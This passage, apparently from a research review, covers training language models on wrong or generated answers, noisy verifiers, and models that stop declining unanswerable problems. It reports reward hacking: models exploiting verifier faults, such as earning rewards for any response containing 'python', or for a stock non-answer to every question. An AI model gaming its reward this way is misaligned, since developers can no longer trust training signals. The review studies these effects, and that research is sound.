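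Zhu and Kang then trained the same Qwen model on the verified wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with right answers on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, an easier competition. When only 10 percent of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. When half were wrong, training with five modified algorithms still gave accuracy 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training with the ordinary algorithm on right answers.

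A model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box scored from about the same to 5.6 points higher than the model trained on wrong answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong answers had scored 10 points higher than training with this reward. Right answers hidden in Shao and colleagues' data could explain some of that advantage.

The two results differ less than they seem to. The loss on MATH-500 was 5 points in one experiment and 9 in the other, and in both the model's first attempt was better than before training. The damage is clearer when the model gets several attempts at each problem. Zhu and Kang's model then scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one, so it could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before.

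The model trained on wrong answers earned about two and a half times as much reward during training as the one trained on right answers. It already tended to give those wrong answers, so they were easy to match. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the wrong answers were working better. But the model's answers became less varied and its reasoning shorter, falling from 1,343 to 932 tokens (words or pieces of words) on AIME problems.

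The cleaned collection also helps interpret the majority-vote result. If Shao and colleagues labelled all of DeepScaleR, about a third of the majority-vote answers were wrong. The model trained on all of them still scored within 2 points of the one trained on correct answers, at least on MATH-500.

### Human errors in database questions

Zhu and Kang repeated the comparison with mistakes people had made. They took 600 random training items from BIRD, a benchmark of database questions and SQL queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 items (62 percent). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions and tested them on corrected questions. Training on the originals lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

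The team corrected the bad items instead of deleting them, so part of the loss is the missed benefit of training on the corrected items, as with the repaired R-Zero questions.

Human-written pairs can be worse than generated ones, so they may be an unreliable standard for judging generated data. A pipeline that uses them as examples may also copy their faults. If the drop in score is proportional to the error rate, SemanticAgent's mismatch rate of about 9 percent on BIRD would lower the trained model's score by only about 1 to 2 points.

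An error in a generated pair may do more harm than an error made by a person, because the trained model is more likely to repeat it. The BIRD experiment can't show how much this matters, since all its errors came from people.

### How unreliable can a reward be?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of when reinforcement learning survives a faulty verifier. It uses two rates:

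- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of right attempts that earn a reward.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward.

These correspond to s and e in the filter formula, but they apply to the trained model's attempts instead of to finished pairs. According to the theory, the direction of learning depends only on the difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR

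Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 10 are right, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, so J is 0.5. The verifier rewards eight right attempts and 27 wrong ones. Most of the rewards go to wrong attempts, but training compares each attempt's reward with the average, which is 0.35. Right attempts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so training makes right attempts more probable.

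If the TPR is 0.4 and the FPR is 0.6, J is −0.2. Then 4 of the 10 right attempts and 54 of the 90 wrong ones earn a reward, so the average reward across all attempts is 0.58. Right attempts average 0.4, below the overall average, and wrong ones average 0.6, above it, so training makes wrong attempts more likely.

Training also divides these differences by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap between the average scores of right and wrong attempts is J/σ. When J is positive, the theory predicts that errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If J is 0.5, for instance, training should take about twice as many steps.

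Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program's tests and randomly changed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the held-out problems.

| TPR | FPR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
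| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that rewarding wrong programs does more harm than rejecting right ones. All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with more training.

### Random errors and wrong references

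In that experiment, grading errors were drawn at random, separately for each attempt. A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time. Suppose the reference for Mia's problem is 9 instead of 13. No correct attempt earns a reward, so the TPR for this problem is 0. If all the wrong attempts answer 9, the FPR is 1 and J is −1. If none of them do, the FPR is 0 and J is 0.

An average over the whole collection can hide problems on which training does harm. Suppose 30 percent of the references are wrong, half of the wrong attempts on those problems match them, and the model does equally well on every problem. The overall true positive rate (TPR) is then 0.7, the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.15, and J, the difference between them, is 0.55. At that value the theory predicts that the model learns overall, but on 30 percent of the problems training pushes it towards a wrong answer.

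The theory also seems to overstate the harm of wrong references. When every reference is wrong, J can't be above zero, but Zhu and Kang's model gave more right answers on its first attempt after training than before. This is probably because learning to answer 9 to one problem about pencils doesn't make a model worse at other problems, while better habits of presentation help with them. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, any broken program could earn a reward, so the model could earn rewards on every problem by writing broken programs.

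The coin toss is another exception. Its J is zero, yet the Qwen model gained 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far each training step can change the model and can strengthen habits the model already has. Rad and colleagues' theory assumes steps so small that clipping has no effect. Gupta and Joshi describe competing explanations and consider the question open.

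### Mistakes that a model can reuse

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but the model may fail completely if it learns to repeatedly exploit a mistake in the verifier.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of deliberately faulty verifiers on training. When the verifier rewarded any response that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound verifier. When the fault occurred only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 percent, the model stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally.

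A wrong answer to one problem about pencils teaches a model little that it can apply to other problems, but some faults in generated pairs follow a pattern. The filter in *S³-R1* could keep questions whose reference answer is "Answer not found in documents". If a collection contained many of these, a model could earn rewards by giving that reply to every question. A model could also exploit a loophole in a verifier across the dozens of puzzles it checks.

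Majority-vote labels can turn from harmless to harmful as training proceeds. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37 percent of the labels were right at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers varied so much that they rarely matched a wrong label. As training makes the answers more alike, wrong answers match wrong labels more often and are rewarded. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

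*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) includes a comparison that the experiment with repaired questions lacked. Its three training runs used true labels, majority-vote labels, and majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. The model trained on all the majority-vote labels improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Removing the wrong labels kept performance stable. Because the removal added no good pairs, this is fairly direct evidence that the wrong labels caused the deterioration.

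How many wrong answers a model can tolerate also depends on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced between 0 and 90 percent of the reference answers with wrong ones. A Llama model trained on maths did noticeably worse on test problems once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in its earlier training data. The Llama model earned nearly the same training reward at every error rate, which suggests it was memorising the answers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning beforehand made it better at learning from unreliable rewards.

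Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

### Fine-tuning on unreliable solutions

For supervised fine-tuning, the evidence seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had one Qwen model write 150,000 maths problems and another write three solutions to each. They selected pairs in several ways and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B, a small model, on each selection. The last column gives the results after they cut every selection to the same size.

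| Pairs kept | Number | GSM8K | MATH | MATH, with 45,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three solutions agree | 45,000 | 82.9% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| A model considers the problem solvable | 70,000 | 84.1% | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| At least two solutions agree | 90,000 | 84.5% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| All problems, first solution | 150,000 | 84.8% | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| All problems, majority solution where there is one | 150,000 | 86.4% | 60.9% | 56.6% |

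Keeping every problem worked better than keeping only those with reliable solutions, although many of the extra solutions must have been wrong. For 60,000 problems, all three answers differed, so at most one in three was right. For another 45,000, only two answers agreed, so at least one in three was wrong. On average, at least 55,000 of the 150,000 first solutions (37 percent) therefore had a wrong answer, unless the comparison marked some equal answers as different.

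Taking the majority solution where possible changed the answers to about 15,000 problems. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K and fell by 0.2 on MATH. With training sets of equal size, training on the most reliable pairs gave only 0.6 points higher accuracy on MATH than training on the first solutions. That comparison mixes the effects of reliability and difficulty, because problems on which all three solutions agree tend to be easier.

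When Seegmiller and colleagues applied the solvability filter to the human-written MATH test, it rejected 30 percent of the problems, including half of the hardest ones. Much of what it removed from the generated set was therefore probably sound, so the filter's poor result doesn't show that ill-posed problems are harmless.

Solution quality did matter when a weaker model wrote all the solutions. With 50,000 problems, switching to a weaker solver lowered the trained model's MATH score from 56.4 to 49.3 percent, although its GSM8K score rose from 82.5 to 85.1 percent.

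### Do the findings conflict?

I don't think the two sets of experiments conflict, because a doubtful pair can be better than no pair and still much worse than a correct one. Seegmiller and colleagues compare keeping a doubtful pair with dropping it, while Zhu and Kang compare a wrong answer with the right answer to the same problem.

The effect of a faulty pair also depends on the training method. A model fine-tuned on a solution that goes wrong near the end can still learn from the sound steps, but in reinforcement learning, even a fully sound attempt gets no reward if the reference is wrong.

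The two studies also differ in the kind of errors their data contained. The solutions in *FLAMES* came from a model that solves 83.6 percent of MATH, while the model trained on them started at 36.2 percent, so even a faulty solution could teach it something. For 60,000 problems, all three answers disagreed, which means many of the mistakes were scattered across different answers. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, every wrong answer was the trained model's own most common answer, the kind of mistake that reinforcement learning strengthens most easily.

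These differences support Zhou and colleagues' decision to keep unverified pairs out of reinforcement learning. But no experiment described here separates the effects of the training method from those of the type of error. That would require training one model with both methods on the same problems, with scattered mistakes in one version of the data and repeated ones in the other.

### Learning to answer every question

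Accuracy scores may not reflect everything a model learns from faulty pairs. In *SWE-smith*, the wording of bug reports changed how often a model tried to reproduce a bug far more than it changed the model's score. A model trained on ill-posed problems may also stop indicating when it can't answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models by reinforcement learning on ordinary DeepScaleR problems. They then tested the models on problems without a definite answer, telling them to reply "I don't know" if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models declined to answer 1 percent or fewer after training.

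One of the paper's examples starts with consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers begin with 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

These models lost the habit of declining to answer, even though their training included no deliberately faulty problems. During training, "I don't know" never earned a reward, while a guess sometimes did. Shi and colleagues didn't train models on unanswerable problems paired with invented answers, the fault that generation pipelines produce. Such pairs would probably make models even less likely to decline, because a model could earn rewards for inventing the missing condition.

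To test a remedy, the team used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to make some training problems unanswerable, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows the effect of replacing 10 percent of the training problems this way.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
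| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. That fits the MATH-500 results better than the AMC results, although the AMC test has only 40 problems. The two larger Qwen models also declined 94 and 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions. This could reflect good judgment or a general tendency to decline factual questions, and testing the models on answerable ones would help distinguish the two.

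The remedy also produces some faulty pairs. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems by hand and judged 87 percent of the alterations correct. If some of the incorrectly altered problems were still solvable, training rewarded the model for declining problems it should have answered.
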